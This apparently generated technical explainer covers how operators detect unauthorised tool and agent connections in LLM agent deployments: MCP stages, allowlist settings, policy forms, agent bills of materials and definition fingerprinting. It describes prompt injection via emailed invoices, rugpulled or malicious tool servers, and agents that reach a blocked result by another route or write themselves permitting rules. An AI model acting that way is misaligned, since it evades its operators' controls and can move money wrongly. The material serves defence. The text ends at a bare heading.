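# Detecting unauthorised tool and agent connections in deployed LLM agent systems

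## Tools, agents and the connections between them

A language model by itself takes in and produces text. Organisations run these models inside larger programs that search mailboxes, query databases, send payments and pass work to other models. Each of these abilities depends on a connection, which is a link through which the model can use, or does use, something outside itself. The system's operator normally has rules about which connections are allowed. Detecting unauthorised connections means recording the connections in a running system, comparing them with those rules and reporting any that break them.

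Detecting unauthorised connections was a smaller task when engineers joined systems by hand. They read the interface documents, reviewed the security and wrote the connector, so a reviewer could find the links in the code. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes how MCP changed this by giving models one standard way to discover and call tools. End users can now attach new tools without an engineer. The paper adds that nobody can determine beforehand exactly which sequence of tools the model will invoke.

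### Agents, harnesses and tool servers

A tool is a function with a name and a set of arguments, such as `get_invoice` with an invoice number. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it outputs a structured request. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model may then request another tool or give a final answer. A model running in this loop is an agent. An agent's effects on the outside world therefore start in its harness, but they can continue outside it. For example, a command-line tool can launch programs that open their own connections.

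A tool server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents, usually over MCP. It can run on the same machine as the harness or on a machine owned by another company. MCP's documents call the program in the harness's position the host. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host controls connection permissions, enforces security policy and keeps the full conversation, while each server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. This separation protects data, but it also means that a bank's tool server cannot see what the same agent did in a mailbox a minute earlier.

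A sub-agent is an agent working on a task that another agent gave it. It runs in its own loop and may have more or fewer tools than the agent that gave it the task. An agent can delegate by calling a tool. Hermes, the agent program that Nous Research's *Tool Search* documents, loads a tool named `delegate_task` by default, along with its terminal and file tools.

### An accounts-payable example

In this example, a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. The example and all its figures are invented. The coordinator agent divides up the day's work. The reader agent finds invoices in the mailbox and matches them to purchase orders in the ledger, and the payer agent pays the invoices that match. Three tool servers offer a total of twelve tools.

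| Tool server | Tools it offers | Reader may use | Payer may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | `search`, `read`, `send`, `delete` | `search`, `read` | none |
| Ledger | `list_invoices`, `get_invoice`, `match_order`, `mark_paid`, `edit_supplier` | `list_invoices`, `get_invoice`, `match_order` | `get_invoice`, `mark_paid` |
| Bank | `get_payee`, `create_payment`, `add_payee` | none | `get_payee`, `create_payment` |

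The coordinator has no tools. It may delegate to the reader and the payer, neither of which may delegate to anyone. With three agents and twelve tools, there are 36 possible agent-tool links, and the company allows 9 of them, 5 for the reader and 4 for the payer. There are also 6 possible links from one agent to another, counting each direction separately, and the company allows 2.

The rules are there for security. Anyone can e-mail the company an invoice, so the reader processes text written by strangers, which may contain instructions aimed at the model. Errico and colleagues use Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The reader already has the first two, through the ledger and the incoming mail, and the mail server's `send` tool would give it the third.

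### The four stages of an MCP connection

An MCP connection can reach four stages: configured, listed, shown to the model, and called. A tool can stop at any of them. The ledger server's `get_invoice` goes through all four on its way to the reader.

The configured stage begins when the reader's harness holds an entry for the ledger server. The entry consists of an address or a launch command, usually with a credential (a token or key that proves a right to connect). The harness and the server may not have exchanged any messages yet. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a simple design in which the application connects to its configured servers and records what each one supports. Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* describes a harness that instead keeps a registry of available servers and connects to one only when the model determines that it needs that server's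 capabilities. A configuration entry is therefore good evidence that the agent could reach a server, but poor evidence that it has done so.

Next the harness sends the ledger server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool it offers. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a plain-language description, a schema for the arguments and some optional fields. The reply may include `mark_paid` and `edit_supplier`, which the reader is not permitted to use, or it may omit them, because the specification allows a server to tailor the list to the credential sent with the request. The list can change while the system runs. A harness can subscribe to change notices, but the protocol provides only best-effort delivery and calls for clients to keep polling as well. A reply can also carry a freshness hint, five minutes in the project's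 own example, so a harness may briefly be working from an old list.

After a tool is listed, the harness still has to copy its definition into the model's context, the text that the model processes when it produces its next output. A simple harness copies every definition at the start of the conversation. With hundreds of tools, the definitions take up many tokens, the fragments of text that models process. In an illustration from Model Context Protocol, they take about 150,000 tokens, compared with about 2,000 when the harness loads only what the task requires. Large harnesses therefore give the model a search tool and add a definition to the context only once the model has searched for it. A harness can also withhold definitions as a matter of policy. If the reader's harness never shows `mark_paid` to the model, the model is unlikely to request it, but the ledger server would still carry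 out a call to it from anyone with a sufficient credential.

In the last stage the model outputs a request for `get_invoice` with an invoice number. The harness sends this to the ledger server as a `tools/call` message and passes the result back to the model. A log that kept only the tool names in the model's own requests would be incomplete under two designs that the same best-practice guide offers. In one, the harness routes every call through a generic tool, `call_tool`, and the real tool's name appears among the arguments. In the other, the model writes a short script that calls several tools, and the harness forwards each call but returns only the final output to the model.

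The stage affects what an operator can conclude. If the ledger server lists `edit_supplier` to the reader, the reader may have the means to change a supplier's details. A `tools/call` message for `edit_supplier` is evidence that the reader tried to make a change, and the server's reply usually shows whether it succeeded.

### Connections from agent to agent

MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while the separate Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent finds another and delegates work to it. Google published A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. An agent that accepts work over A2A publishes an Agent Card, which A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines as a JSON document (structured text that programs can read) giving the agent's identity, capabilities, skills, address and authentication requirements. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A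 v1.0*, describes the usual sequence, in which a client fetches the card from a fixed path on the agent's web domain, picks an address from it and sends a message. The remote agent then answers directly or opens a task whose progress the client can follow. The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client learns the task's state and receives its output but doesn't learn which model, memory or tools the agent uses. If the coordinator delegated to an outside agent over A2A, the company could record that link, but the protocol would give it no information about the outside agent's own connections.

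Agents can also reach each other without A2A. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which one agent appears to others as an MCP server. A coding agent, for example, can use a database agent's tools as if they belonged to an ordinary server. In a log of MCP traffic, handing work to such an agent looks like any other tool call.

### What a connection record contains

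A program needs connections in a uniform format to compare them with rules. Each connection can be recorded in seven fields. The deployment and the entries below are invented.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The particular running agent | reader, instance 7 |
| Role | The position that the rules refer to | reader |
| Component | The tool and its server, or the other agent | `get_invoice` on the ledger server |
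| Fingerprint | A cryptographic hash of the component's definition or code | a short string of letters and digits |
| Address | Where the component runs | the ledger machine, port 8443 |
| Credential | An identifier for the token or key in use, never the secret itself | the ledger token for readers |
| Time | When the observation took place | 09:14:05 |

Agent and role need separate fields because the company may run several readers at once under the same rules, and an investigator will want to know which of them made a call. The component field needs the server as well as the tool, because Model Context Protocol requires tool names to be unique only within a server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. Under the protocol, the names servers give themselves may also coincide, so the operator has to assign its own server names. A fingerprint changes when the material behind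 it changes, which lets a program detect that a familiar name now belongs to something different. Recording the stage of each observation alongside the seven fields is useful because a listed tool and a called tool would otherwise produce the same record.

Some of the seven fields are easier to fill than others. In the July 2026 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026), HTTP requests carry the method and tool name in their headers, where a proxy can read them without parsing the message body. Requests also carry the client's name and version, but the client supplies these itself, and they describe the program that sent the request. The coordinator, reader and payer could all run inside one program, so finding out which agent made a call usually takes evidence from the harness. The number of fields an operator can fill depends on the choice of observation points, the places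 where a system records its connections.

### Four kinds of violation

A declared constraint is a written, machine-checkable rule about connections. An unauthorised connection is one that breaks a declared constraint, whether or not it does harm. There are four kinds of breach, which appear in different fields of the record.

An **unknown component** is a tool or server that the agent connects to but that is missing from the operator's inventory. For example, an employee might install a server for Slack, the workplace chat service, so that the invoice-reading agent can post a message whenever an invoice fails to match. When Errico and colleagues wrote, Slack had no official MCP server, but the public Python package index held two packages with official-sounding names, `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`. The official MCP registry would have been little help in judging them, because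 it required publishers to prove they owned a code repository or domain but did not review their code.

**A changed component** has a name and address that match the inventory but a fingerprint that does not. The change breaks a rule if the operator approved a particular version. Errico and colleagues describe "rugpull" attacks, in which someone alters a server after users have come to trust it. Ordinary maintenance can produce the same mismatch. The documentation for Model Context Protocol's TypeScript software kit shows a developer updating a tool on a running server so that its description reads "Run the weekly report and email it". This update is not an attack, but an operator who had approved a tool for running reports would want to know that it now sends email.

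**Wrong agent.** The component is known and unchanged, but the rules do not allow this agent to use it. An example is the reader calling `create_payment`. The company forbids 27 of its 36 agent-tool links. Twelve of them involve `send`, `delete`, `edit_supplier` and `add_payee`, which no agent may use. The other 15 involve tools that some other agent uses legitimately every day, so a list of approved tools that doesn't specify which agents may use them would let all 15 pass.

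An **undeclared agent link** exists when one agent hands work to another without a rule that allows it. The company permits delegation from the coordinator to the reader and from the coordinator to the payer. If the reader delegates a task to the payer without going through the coordinator, text from a stranger's e-mail may pass through one fewer check before it reaches the agent that can move money. Each agent might still call only its permitted tools, in which case a monitor that looked only at tool calls would not detect the link.

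One event can fall under two of these headings. For example, if an employee's new server turns out to have an agent behind it, the connection involves both an unknown component and an undeclared agent link.

### Rule-breaking without malice

Much of the literature is about unauthorised connections caused by attackers, but some are caused by people who are not attackers, like the employee with the Slack server. Errico and colleagues point out that end users who connect servers for everyday work may not realise how much access they are granting. They also describe an "inadvertent adversary", an agent that discloses data or gains access while pursuing its assigned task through well-formed calls. Gaire and colleagues similarly distinguish security failures, which involve unauthorised access or modification, from safety failures, in which a system follows valid instructions to a harmful result.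 They stress that the two overlap, as when a planted document leads a model to delete a database as though it had the authority.

The monitor is the component that compares observed connections with the declared constraints while the system runs. It can detect a broken rule from the connection record and the rule alone, without establishing anyone's intentions. This is useful because a single connection record seldom contains evidence of intent.

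Some harmful connections are authorised. If the payer sends money for a forged invoice through `create_payment`, it has used a permitted tool in its permitted role. Errico and colleagues report an unofficial server for Postmark, an e-mail delivery service, that silently copied every sent message to attackers. If a company had approved that server, every call to it would have satisfied the rules. Detecting these cases requires other methods, such as inspecting the content of calls or vetting software before approving it.

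### Detecting and blocking

Detecting a connection means correctly reporting it, and blocking a connection means stopping it from taking effect. Only the harness, the tool server or a gateway (a proxy between agents and tool servers) can block a connection, because only they are in the path of the call. The human confirmation that Model Context Protocol recommends for tool calls is a blocking control.

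A blocking component must act before the call goes through, so it has little time and can use only the information available at that moment. If it mistakenly blocks `create_payment`, a supplier goes unpaid. A detector can combine records from several places and report an hour later, and a mistaken report takes up somebody's attention. But if a correct report comes an hour after an unauthorised payment, the money may already be unrecoverable. Detection at the earlier stages reduces this problem somewhat, because the operator can learn that the bank server appears in the reader's configuration, or lists `create_payment` to the reader, before any call takes place.

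Operators who block unauthorised calls still have reason to detect them, because a blocked agent may try again. Errico and colleagues report that over-helpful agents respond to a refusal by trying to reach the same result by another path. If a gateway blocked the reader's call to `create_payment` but kept no record, the operator would not know to look for the next attempt, which might be a task that the reader delegates to the payer.

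## Writing down which connections are allowed

The accounts-payable company has decided that its agents may use nine of the 36 agent-tool links and two of the six delegation links. A monitor cannot apply that decision until somebody writes it as rules that a program can check. The rules can take four forms: a list of named connections, a rule over attributes, a structural rule, and a rule about order or time. The forms differ in how closely they reproduce the decision and in how much work they need when the system changes. The company's rules and labels below are invented, like the rest of the example.

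### Lists, attributes and structure

A list names each permitted connection, for example "the reader may call `get_invoice` on the ledger server". The company needs eleven lines, two for delegation and nine for tools, each of which names both the tool and its server. A list gives a definite answer for every pair of agent and tool, and a reviewer can follow it without knowing how the tools work. However, it doesn't restrict what a call contains, so the payer may send any amount to anyone through `create_payment`. It also needs constant upkeep. If the ledger server splits `get_invoice` into two tools, the monitor will report every use of the new tools until somebody edits the lines for both the reader and the payer. This is manageable with twelve tools, but a company with 40 agents and 300 tools would have 12,000 pairs to consider.

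An attribute rule describes permitted connections by their properties. Suppose the company labels every tool as read or write and gives it one of four data classes: mail, invoices, supplier details or payments. `get_payee`, `add_payee` and `edit_supplier` go under supplier details, and `create_payment` is the only payments tool. One rule, "readers may use tools that only read mail or invoices", then replaces the reader's five lines and admits the same five tools. For the payer, the company writes "payers may read and write invoices, read supplier details and write payments". This admits six tools where the list had four, because `list_invoices` and `match_order` also read invoices. The company could add another label to exclude those two, but with enough labels it would be maintaining a list again.

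*AutoMOOSE* (2026), which describes a group of agents that run physics simulations, contains a working rule for which tools each agent may call. Every agent may call the read-only tools, but only the agent in the Runner role may call tools that launch or change a simulation. A developer who adds a tool needs to give it only one label, instead of writing a line for each agent.

A label records what a tool is supposed to handle, which may differ from what it handles in a given session. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a file reader cleared for confidential data that might open only public documents in one session and a restricted document, above its clearance, in another. It proposes labelling data when the agent opens it and keeping a sensitivity level for the session that can rise but never fall. The company has the same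 gap, because its mail tools carry the mail label but a supplier's message may contain bank details, and the reader's rule does not specify whether the reader may see them.

Structural rules come from software engineering, where architects write "A can use B" or "A cannot use B" about the parts of a program and a checker compares the source code with those statements. For the company, the parts are agents and servers:

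- The reader can use the mail server and the ledger server.
- The payer can use the ledger server and the bank server.
- The coordinator can use the reader and the payer.
- Nothing else can use anything.

These rules are short, and most maintenance, such as adding a tool to the ledger server, doesn't require editing them. They are also loose, because they allow every tool on a permitted server. The reader can use all nine mail and ledger tools and the payer all eight ledger and bank tools, including `send` for the reader and `add_payee` for the payer, which the company forbids to everyone. The author of the rules also has to say whether "cannot use" covers indirect routes. The reader has no direct link to the bank server, but if it could delegate to the payer, it could cause a payment.

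| Form | What the company writes | Agent-tool links admitted | What forces an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Nine lines | 9 | A new, renamed or split tool |
| Attributes | Two rules and twelve labelled tools | 11 | A new tool, which needs a label |
| Structure | Four agent-to-server permissions | 17 | A new server or role |
| Order | A condition on `create_payment` | None of its own; it narrows one of the nine | A change in the payment procedure |

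The company can combine the forms and require each connection to satisfy all of them. The list then defines exactly which connections are allowed, and the structural rule "the reader cannot use the bank server" protects against mistakes in the list. If someone mistakenly adds a line giving the reader `create_payment`, the structural rule still forbids the call.

### Order and time

Some permissions depend on what has already happened. The payer should call `create_payment` for an invoice only after the reader has called `match_order` for the same invoice. The rule must name the reader because the attribute rules above also let the payer call `match_order`. If the rule required only an earlier match, the payer could match an invoice and then pay it with no second agent involved.

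*Sapien* (2026) offers a language for such rules, based on regular expressions, in which a policy describes the sequences of tool calls that an agent may make. When the agent proposes a call, the engine appends it to the calls made so far and permits it only if the result is the beginning of a permitted sequence. The language can also store a value from one call and compare it with a value in a later call, so a match for invoice 881 would permit a payment for invoice 881 but not for invoice 882.

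*ActPlane* (2026) applies comparable conditions in the operating system. One of its rules reminds a coding agent to rerun a code generator before committing if the generator's input schema has changed. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies them earlier, while the model is generating its request, so that the model produces only calls that comply.

A rule about clock time, such as "No payments between 18:00 and 08:00", is simpler to check than a rule about order because it needs only the time field of a single connection record, not the history of earlier connections. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that rules depending on earlier steps can only be enforced at run time, because ordinary access control ignores everything before the current request. A reviewer can compare a configuration file with a list of allowed connections, but the file does not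 show the order in which an agent will make its calls.

The drawback is that the monitor must keep state. It must combine records from the reader and the payer in the right order, and the company must decide how long a match stays valid. If the record of a match is lost, a legitimate payment looks like a violation. *Sapien* also permits conditions written in plain language, which a language model evaluates. These can check things the other forms cannot, such as whether an e-mail is about a refund, but the model's mistakes then lead to mistakes in applying the rule.

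### When no rule applies

A set of rules needs a default for connections it does not mention. Default deny forbids a connection unless a rule allows it, while default allow permits a connection unless a rule forbids it.

Default-deny and default-allow policies can permit the same links when they are first written. The company could allow nine agent-tool links and deny the rest, or forbid 27 and allow the rest. The policies differ once the system changes. If the ledger server adds a thirteenth tool, three new agent-tool links become possible, one for each agent. Default deny forbids all three, while default allow permits them until somebody notices. The employee's Slack server is a clearer case, because nobody at the company could have written a rule against a server they had never heard of. A connection to an unknown component therefore breaks a rule only under default deny.

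Default deny produces more reports about harmless connections, because every legitimate new tool counts as a violation until somebody adds it to the list. If approval takes a week, employees have a reason to look for ways around the rules. An operator might reasonably accept an attribute rule that automatically admits new low-stakes reading tools, but the delay is justified for the bank server.

A permission alone also omits information that an operator needs when it fails. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes that each constraint carry its source, its class, the exact test, the point at which the system applies the test, and the response to a failure. For `create_payment`, the source might be the company's payment policy and the test "the caller has the payer role". The class determines when the system applies the test. It tests hard constraints before or during the call, and soft ones, such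 as spending limits over a period, on partial or completed actions. A third class goes to a human. In 50 runs of a simulated procurement task with different random seeds, the system executed no action that broke a hard constraint as long as the tests were exact. These results come from simulation, not a real deployment, and Besanson points out that if a test misses a kind of harm, auditors can check the system only against the wrong specification.

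### Claude Code's server policies

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a documented way to declare server connections. By default, anyone running it can connect any MCP server they choose. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes how an administrator can restrict this access.

The strictest method is a file called `managed-mcp.json`, which an administrator places in a protected system folder. Claude Code loads the servers in that file and refuses any that users try to add, including those from a plugin or a command-line option. An empty file turns off nearly all MCP servers.

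The alternative is a pair of settings, `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`, that filter the servers users have configured for themselves. Before loading a server, Claude Code merges the lists from every settings file that applies. It refuses the server if any entry in the merged denylist matches, and nothing can override that refusal. Otherwise, it looks for a match in the allowlist. If no settings file contains an allowlist, every server that passed the denylist loads. If the allowlist exists but is empty, no server loads except some that are exempt from the check.

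#### When the allowlist is only advisory

Claude Code merges allowlists from every settings file, including the one in the user's home folder, so a user can add entries beyond those the administrator permitted. The administrator can prevent this only by setting `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to true, which makes Claude Code ignore every allowlist outside the managed settings. Anthropic warns that the similarly named `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` locks a different set of rules and does not affect the allowlist. Denylists always merge, so users can still prohibit more than the administrator does.

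#### Names, addresses and commands

An entry can identify a server by name, by URL, or by the command that starts it on the user's machine. The name is a label the user typed when adding the server. Anyone can call any server `github`, so Anthropic states that name entries are "not a security control". A URL determines where the traffic goes, and a command determines which program starts, so relabelling a different server is not enough to match either kind of entry.

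The documentation's matching rules also leave a gap when an allowlist mixes entry types. If the list contains any URL entries, every remote server must match one of them, and if it contains any command entries, every local server must match one of those. An allowlist with URL entries, a name entry for `ledger` and no command entries would therefore still admit any local program that a user named `ledger`.

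The stronger entries also have limits. Claude Code requires a command and its arguments to match exactly and in order, but it does not compare the environment variables set for the command, some of which change what a program loads at startup. A URL pattern with a full host name and no port matches only the standard port. The company's ledger server listens on port 8443, so an allowlist entry without that port would block it. A denylist entry without the port would leave a server on port 8443 unblocked.

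#### Servers that the filter does not reach

Some servers are exempt from the allowlist, including most that the organisation itself supplies and built-in ones such as the link to the user's code editor. Servers that run inside the application that started the session are exempt from the denylist too. Separate organisation settings control the connectors that Anthropic's desktop application delivers to its own sessions. None of the lists applies to a different agent program on the same laptop.

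These exemptions have changed between versions. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code checked every server in `managed-mcp.json` against the allowlist, if there was one. It now exempts most of them. If an administrator had used the allowlist to block some of those servers, they would load after the upgrade even though the allowlist hadn't changed, and Anthropic says that users get no prompt or notice.

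The settings also apply to whole servers. If the company ran its reader in Claude Code, an allowlist could allow the ledger server but could not distinguish `get_invoice` from `mark_paid`, so it would amount to the structural rule above. The company also could not use centrally delivered settings to give readers and payers different lists, because Anthropic applies those settings to all users. It could instead deploy a separate `managed-mcp.json` to each group's machines.

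GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) announced the same two keys for its Copilot clients, again with entries by URL, command or name. An organisation that uses both products can write similar rules for each but must keep them in separate files.

### The agent bill of materials

Rules about connections change, so a reviewer needs a record of the last approved version. One precedent is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the packages inside a program. Such an inventory might list an agent program's browser library, but it would not record whether the agent may send an e-mail without approval.

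In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a further file for that information. For each agent, it records the owner, the version, and the tools with their source, permissions and side effects. It also records the scope of the agent's credentials, which actions need human approval, how the agent delegates to other agents, and the logs that would let an investigator reconstruct an incident. The file refers to existing inventories for packages and models instead of copying them. A field may be marked "unknown", so a reviewer at least knows where to ask.

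Each version of the file can serve as a baseline for the next. Suppose the company approved a version in which the reader has five tools and no way to communicate externally, and a developer then adds the mail server's `send`. A software inventory would show no change, because the model and packages are the same, but comparing the two agent files would show a new tool with an external effect. Dutta and Moharir call this authority drift, a change at deployment level in what an agent is able or permitted to do. A broader credential or a missing approval step can also cause drift.

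To test whether a program could catch such changes, Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format and made up to three random alterations to each description, 33 in all. The alterations included added tools, wider permissions, disabled logging and removed approvals. Their comparison program found all 33 and identified the type of each correctly. The test was easy because they made every change in a field that the program reads. The result shows that a team that keeps the file accurate can review changes automatically. The test did not cover changes that nobody enters in the file, and they acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. If an employee attaches the Slack server to the running reader, the file does not change, and only a comparison with observed connections will reveal the difference.

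They also compute a risk score for each agent, which deserves less weight than the comparison. When they scored the same agents with a second formula, the rankings were similar, but the risk categories matched only 46% of the time.

Other proposals record different things in the inventory. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) adds what a tool server presents to the model, such as its descriptions and high-risk parameters, since these influence which tools the model calls. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) uses a graph that links an agent's fixed capabilities to the states that arise while it runs, so an auditor can trace influence from one agent to another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) supplies a reference format and a program to validate it.

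*AgentFlow* (2026) analyses an agent program's source code to generate the inventory, including which agents can invoke which tools. This saves labour and catches omissions, but because the inventory describes what the program can do, a company that adopted it as its rules would authorise every mistake already in the code. The inventory is better used to check rules that people wrote from the purpose of each agent.

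### Who writes the rules

An agent could reasonably write its own rules, because it has details of the current task that an administrator writing months earlier did not. *ActPlane*'s language is designed to let agents express policy, and *Sapien* allows placeholders in a policy that expand into generated sub-policies during a task. But an invoice with hidden instructions might lead the company's reader agent to write a rule permitting itself `create_payment`. It would then make the payment, and the monitor would report no violation because the call matched the rule.

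Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, call this the authorship hazard. They work on data exchanges between companies, where a machine-readable contract governs who may receive what. They hold that an agent may be subject to a policy but never its author, by which they mean whoever makes the policy binding. An agent may draft a rule, but a human approves the draft, and the publishing system accepts only an approval tied to that exact text. The agent cannot publish anything itself because it has no access to the approval service.

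It can still influence the human. Lee and Lee tested this route with 90 edits to a sample agreement, evaluating each against 344,512 requests. With no filter in place, 75 of the edits changed what the agreement permitted or required. Six of those left the policy text unchanged and only moved a data field to another sensitivity class, for instance by relabelling the recipient of a shipment from an identity to a public trade fact. A check that compared old and new policy text passed all six. Under a narrow reading of its conditions, the check also passed 33 of the other 69, which did change the text, but under a broader reading it caught all 69. Lee and Lee chose the edits, so these proportions don't show how often real drafts cause trouble, but the six relabellings reveal a weakness in any attribute rule. If somebody at the company changed the label on `mark_paid` from write to read, the reader's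 rule would admit it even though the rule itself had not changed. Labels therefore need the same approval as rules. Lee and Lee propose a central registry for labels but have not yet built it.

Letting the tool provider write the rules causes a similar problem, and a company can do this unintentionally. The provider already writes each tool's name and description. If the company also used the provider's read and write labels, a provider that labelled its bank server's `add_payee` tool as read-only would be granting access to its own tool. The provider understands the tool best, so it can reasonably supply a first draft of the rules, but it does not bear the company's losses and may never have heard of the reader. Signing a description can establish who wrote it, but does not make it suitable as a rule.

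Where the rules are kept matters as much as who writes them. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) treats an instruction in a project file as a preference, and managed policy as something a user cannot unset. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* makes the same distinction for prompts, which make a forbidden action less likely but contain no mechanism that prevents it.

In Claude Code, users may add prohibitions to the denylists, but under the managed-only setting only administrators may add permissions. A similar division could work for agents, which might narrow their own access for a task but not extend it. A mistaken prohibition can still do harm, since a payer that cut itself off from the bank server would leave suppliers unpaid. For permissions, Anthropic lets only an organisation's owners edit centrally delivered settings. This requires enough reviewers. Lee and Lee estimate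 one approver for every 20 to 138 participating companies, based on the share of drafts that needed closer review in their tests. Tired approvers may also sign whatever reaches them.

### Checking that a declaration is complete

A reviewer can test a declaration before any monitor uses it.

1. Look for components without consulting the declaration. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists the files in a user's profile where common agent programs declare their MCP servers. Many programs also read files inside individual projects, which the detector evaluated there does not open, so the reviewer should search code repositories as well. A server that turns up in a file but not in the declaration is either a violation or an omission.
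2. Run the rules on every possible pair. The company has 36 agent-tool pairs and six delegation pairs, and the rules should give 42 definite answers, eleven of them "allowed". With the attribute rules in place of the list, the count of allowed pairs would be thirteen, and the reviewer would find the payer's two extra tools. An inventory generated from source code provides another set of pairs to compare.
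3. Invent something. A made-up thirteenth ledger tool and a made-up server should both fail. Anthropic recommends a test of this sort for `managed-mcp.json`: try to add a server at a placeholder address and confirm that Claude Code refuses. The address need not lead anywhere, because the refusal comes before any contact.
4. Match each rule to a field in the connection record. "The reader may not call `mark_paid`" is uncheckable if the available logs identify only the program in which all three agents run.
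5. Write down the exemptions. For Claude Code these would include built-in servers and connectors from the desktop application. Each one needs either another control or a named person who has accepted the gap.
6. Read the "unknown" fields and the labels, and find out who approved them and when. A label that came straight from a tool provider counts as unapproved.
7. Feed in a rule with a deliberate error. Some systems ignore a rule they cannot parse, and others refuse the connection. In the single case that Lee and Lee tried, their gateway refused. If the company's monitor skipped a misspelt prohibition, the connection it was meant to forbid would pass unless default deny also applied.

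## Identifying a tool and noticing when it changes

A rule that lets the reader use `get_invoice` on the ledger server works only if the monitor can recognise that tool. Any server can offer a tool called `get_invoice`, and the genuine one can change after the company has approved it, sometimes while keeping the same name, address and description. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, traces one group of them to this weakness. MCP does not require a server to prove its identity cryptographically or to show that its content is intact. Clients trust a server because of its URL or its path on the local disk, so an operator who wants better evidence has to gather it separately.

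### What each identifier proves

Six kinds of evidence can identify a component. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Identifier | What a match shows | What may differ despite the match |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Two components have the same label | Everything else |
| Launch command or URL | The harness starts the same command or contacts the same address | The code, and the owner of the address |
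| Hash of the tool definition | The model receives the same name, description and arguments | The code that carries out the call |
| Package hash | The downloaded files are identical | Dependencies outside the package, settings, and anything the program loads later |
| Publisher signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed this file | The version, and whether the holder is the publisher or a thief |
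| Attestation | A named party vouches for a stated fact about the component | Anything outside that statement |

The same launch command can run different code at different times, because many commands download a package before starting it. If the command asks for `@latest`, the agent fetches the newest version of the package every time it loads, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), which reports on a whitepaper by the vendor Noma Security. The company can put an exact version number in the command instead, but the installer may still pick newer versions of the package's dependencies unless a lock file fixes those too.

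The domain name in a URL can change owners. Ox Security, a software-security company, collected 5,095 host names from public lists of MCP servers. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), an article by Ox's research lead, reports that 2.3% of those names (about 117) no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Anyone who registered one of these domains would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server. An encrypted connection would not reveal the substitution, because the new owner could obtain a valid certificate for the domain.

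For software that the operator downloads, a package hash is much better evidence, since changing a single byte changes the hash. The operator never receives a remote server's code and so cannot hash it. The provider may publish source code, but the Ox article points out that the server can run entirely different code. The operator can hash the tool definitions in both cases, because every server has to send them to the client.

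A publisher normally signs every release, so a tool still has a valid signature after it changes, and a monitor that checked only signatures would miss the update. A hash reveals the update but doesn't identify who made it. An operator who wants to detect changes and confirm who made them therefore needs both signatures and hashes.

An attestation is a signed statement about a component, for instance that a particular build service produced a package from a particular version of the source code. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, made such statements generally available in October 2023, fifteen months after it introduced its current form of package signing, according to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*. npm signs the tool servers that developers distribute through it like any other packages, so SecureWorld's claim that the agent ecosystem has none of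 npm's controls is too strong for those servers. The claim is closer to the truth for remote servers, because a build attestation describes a package and a client cannot tell whether the remote machine is running that package.

### Computing a definition fingerprint

Suppose the ledger server sends this definition of `get_invoice`. The definition and the hashes below are invented.

```json
{
  "name": "get_invoice",
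  "description": "Return one invoice by number.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "number": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["number"]
  }
}
```

The monitor cannot hash this text directly, because JSON allows the same content to appear with its keys in another order or with different spacing. A harmless upgrade to the server's software could rearrange the text and change the hash. The monitor therefore converts the definition to a canonical form first, which means sorting the keys of every object and removing the spaces between elements:

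```json
{"description":"Return one invoice by number.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"number":{"type":"string"}},"required":["number"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_invoice"}
```

It then encodes the line as bytes and applies SHA-256, a public function that turns an input of any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Say the result begins `7c1e` and ends `a904`. The company stores this result with the approved definition.

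Later the provider replaces the word "Return" with "Approve". The rest of the canonical line is unchanged, but the new hash, which begins `d25b` and ends `3f18`, has no visible relation to the old one. Because the hashes differ, the monitor reports a changed component. Correcting a spelling mistake would have had the same effect, so comparing the hashes doesn't show how large the change was. The company should keep the approved text as well as its hash, because a reviewer needs the text to see which words changed.

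The hash should cover the whole tool definition, including the descriptions and default values of individual arguments, because the model receives all of it. It should exclude fields that describe the reply carrying the tool list, such as an expiry time.

Each tool needs its own hash. A single hash over the ledger server's five tools would change whenever the provider added a sixth, and would not show which tool was responsible. It could also change if the server listed the same tools in a different order, because the Model Context Protocol recommends a consistent order but does not require one. With separate hashes, the monitor compares the set of tool names first and then the hash of each tool.

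Two programs must use the same canonical form to get the same fingerprint for a tool. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard, sorts the keys of objects but leaves lists in their original order. Another scheme, described below, also sorts lists. If an operator switches from one to the other, some fingerprints will change even though the tools have not.

### Signed and versioned definitions

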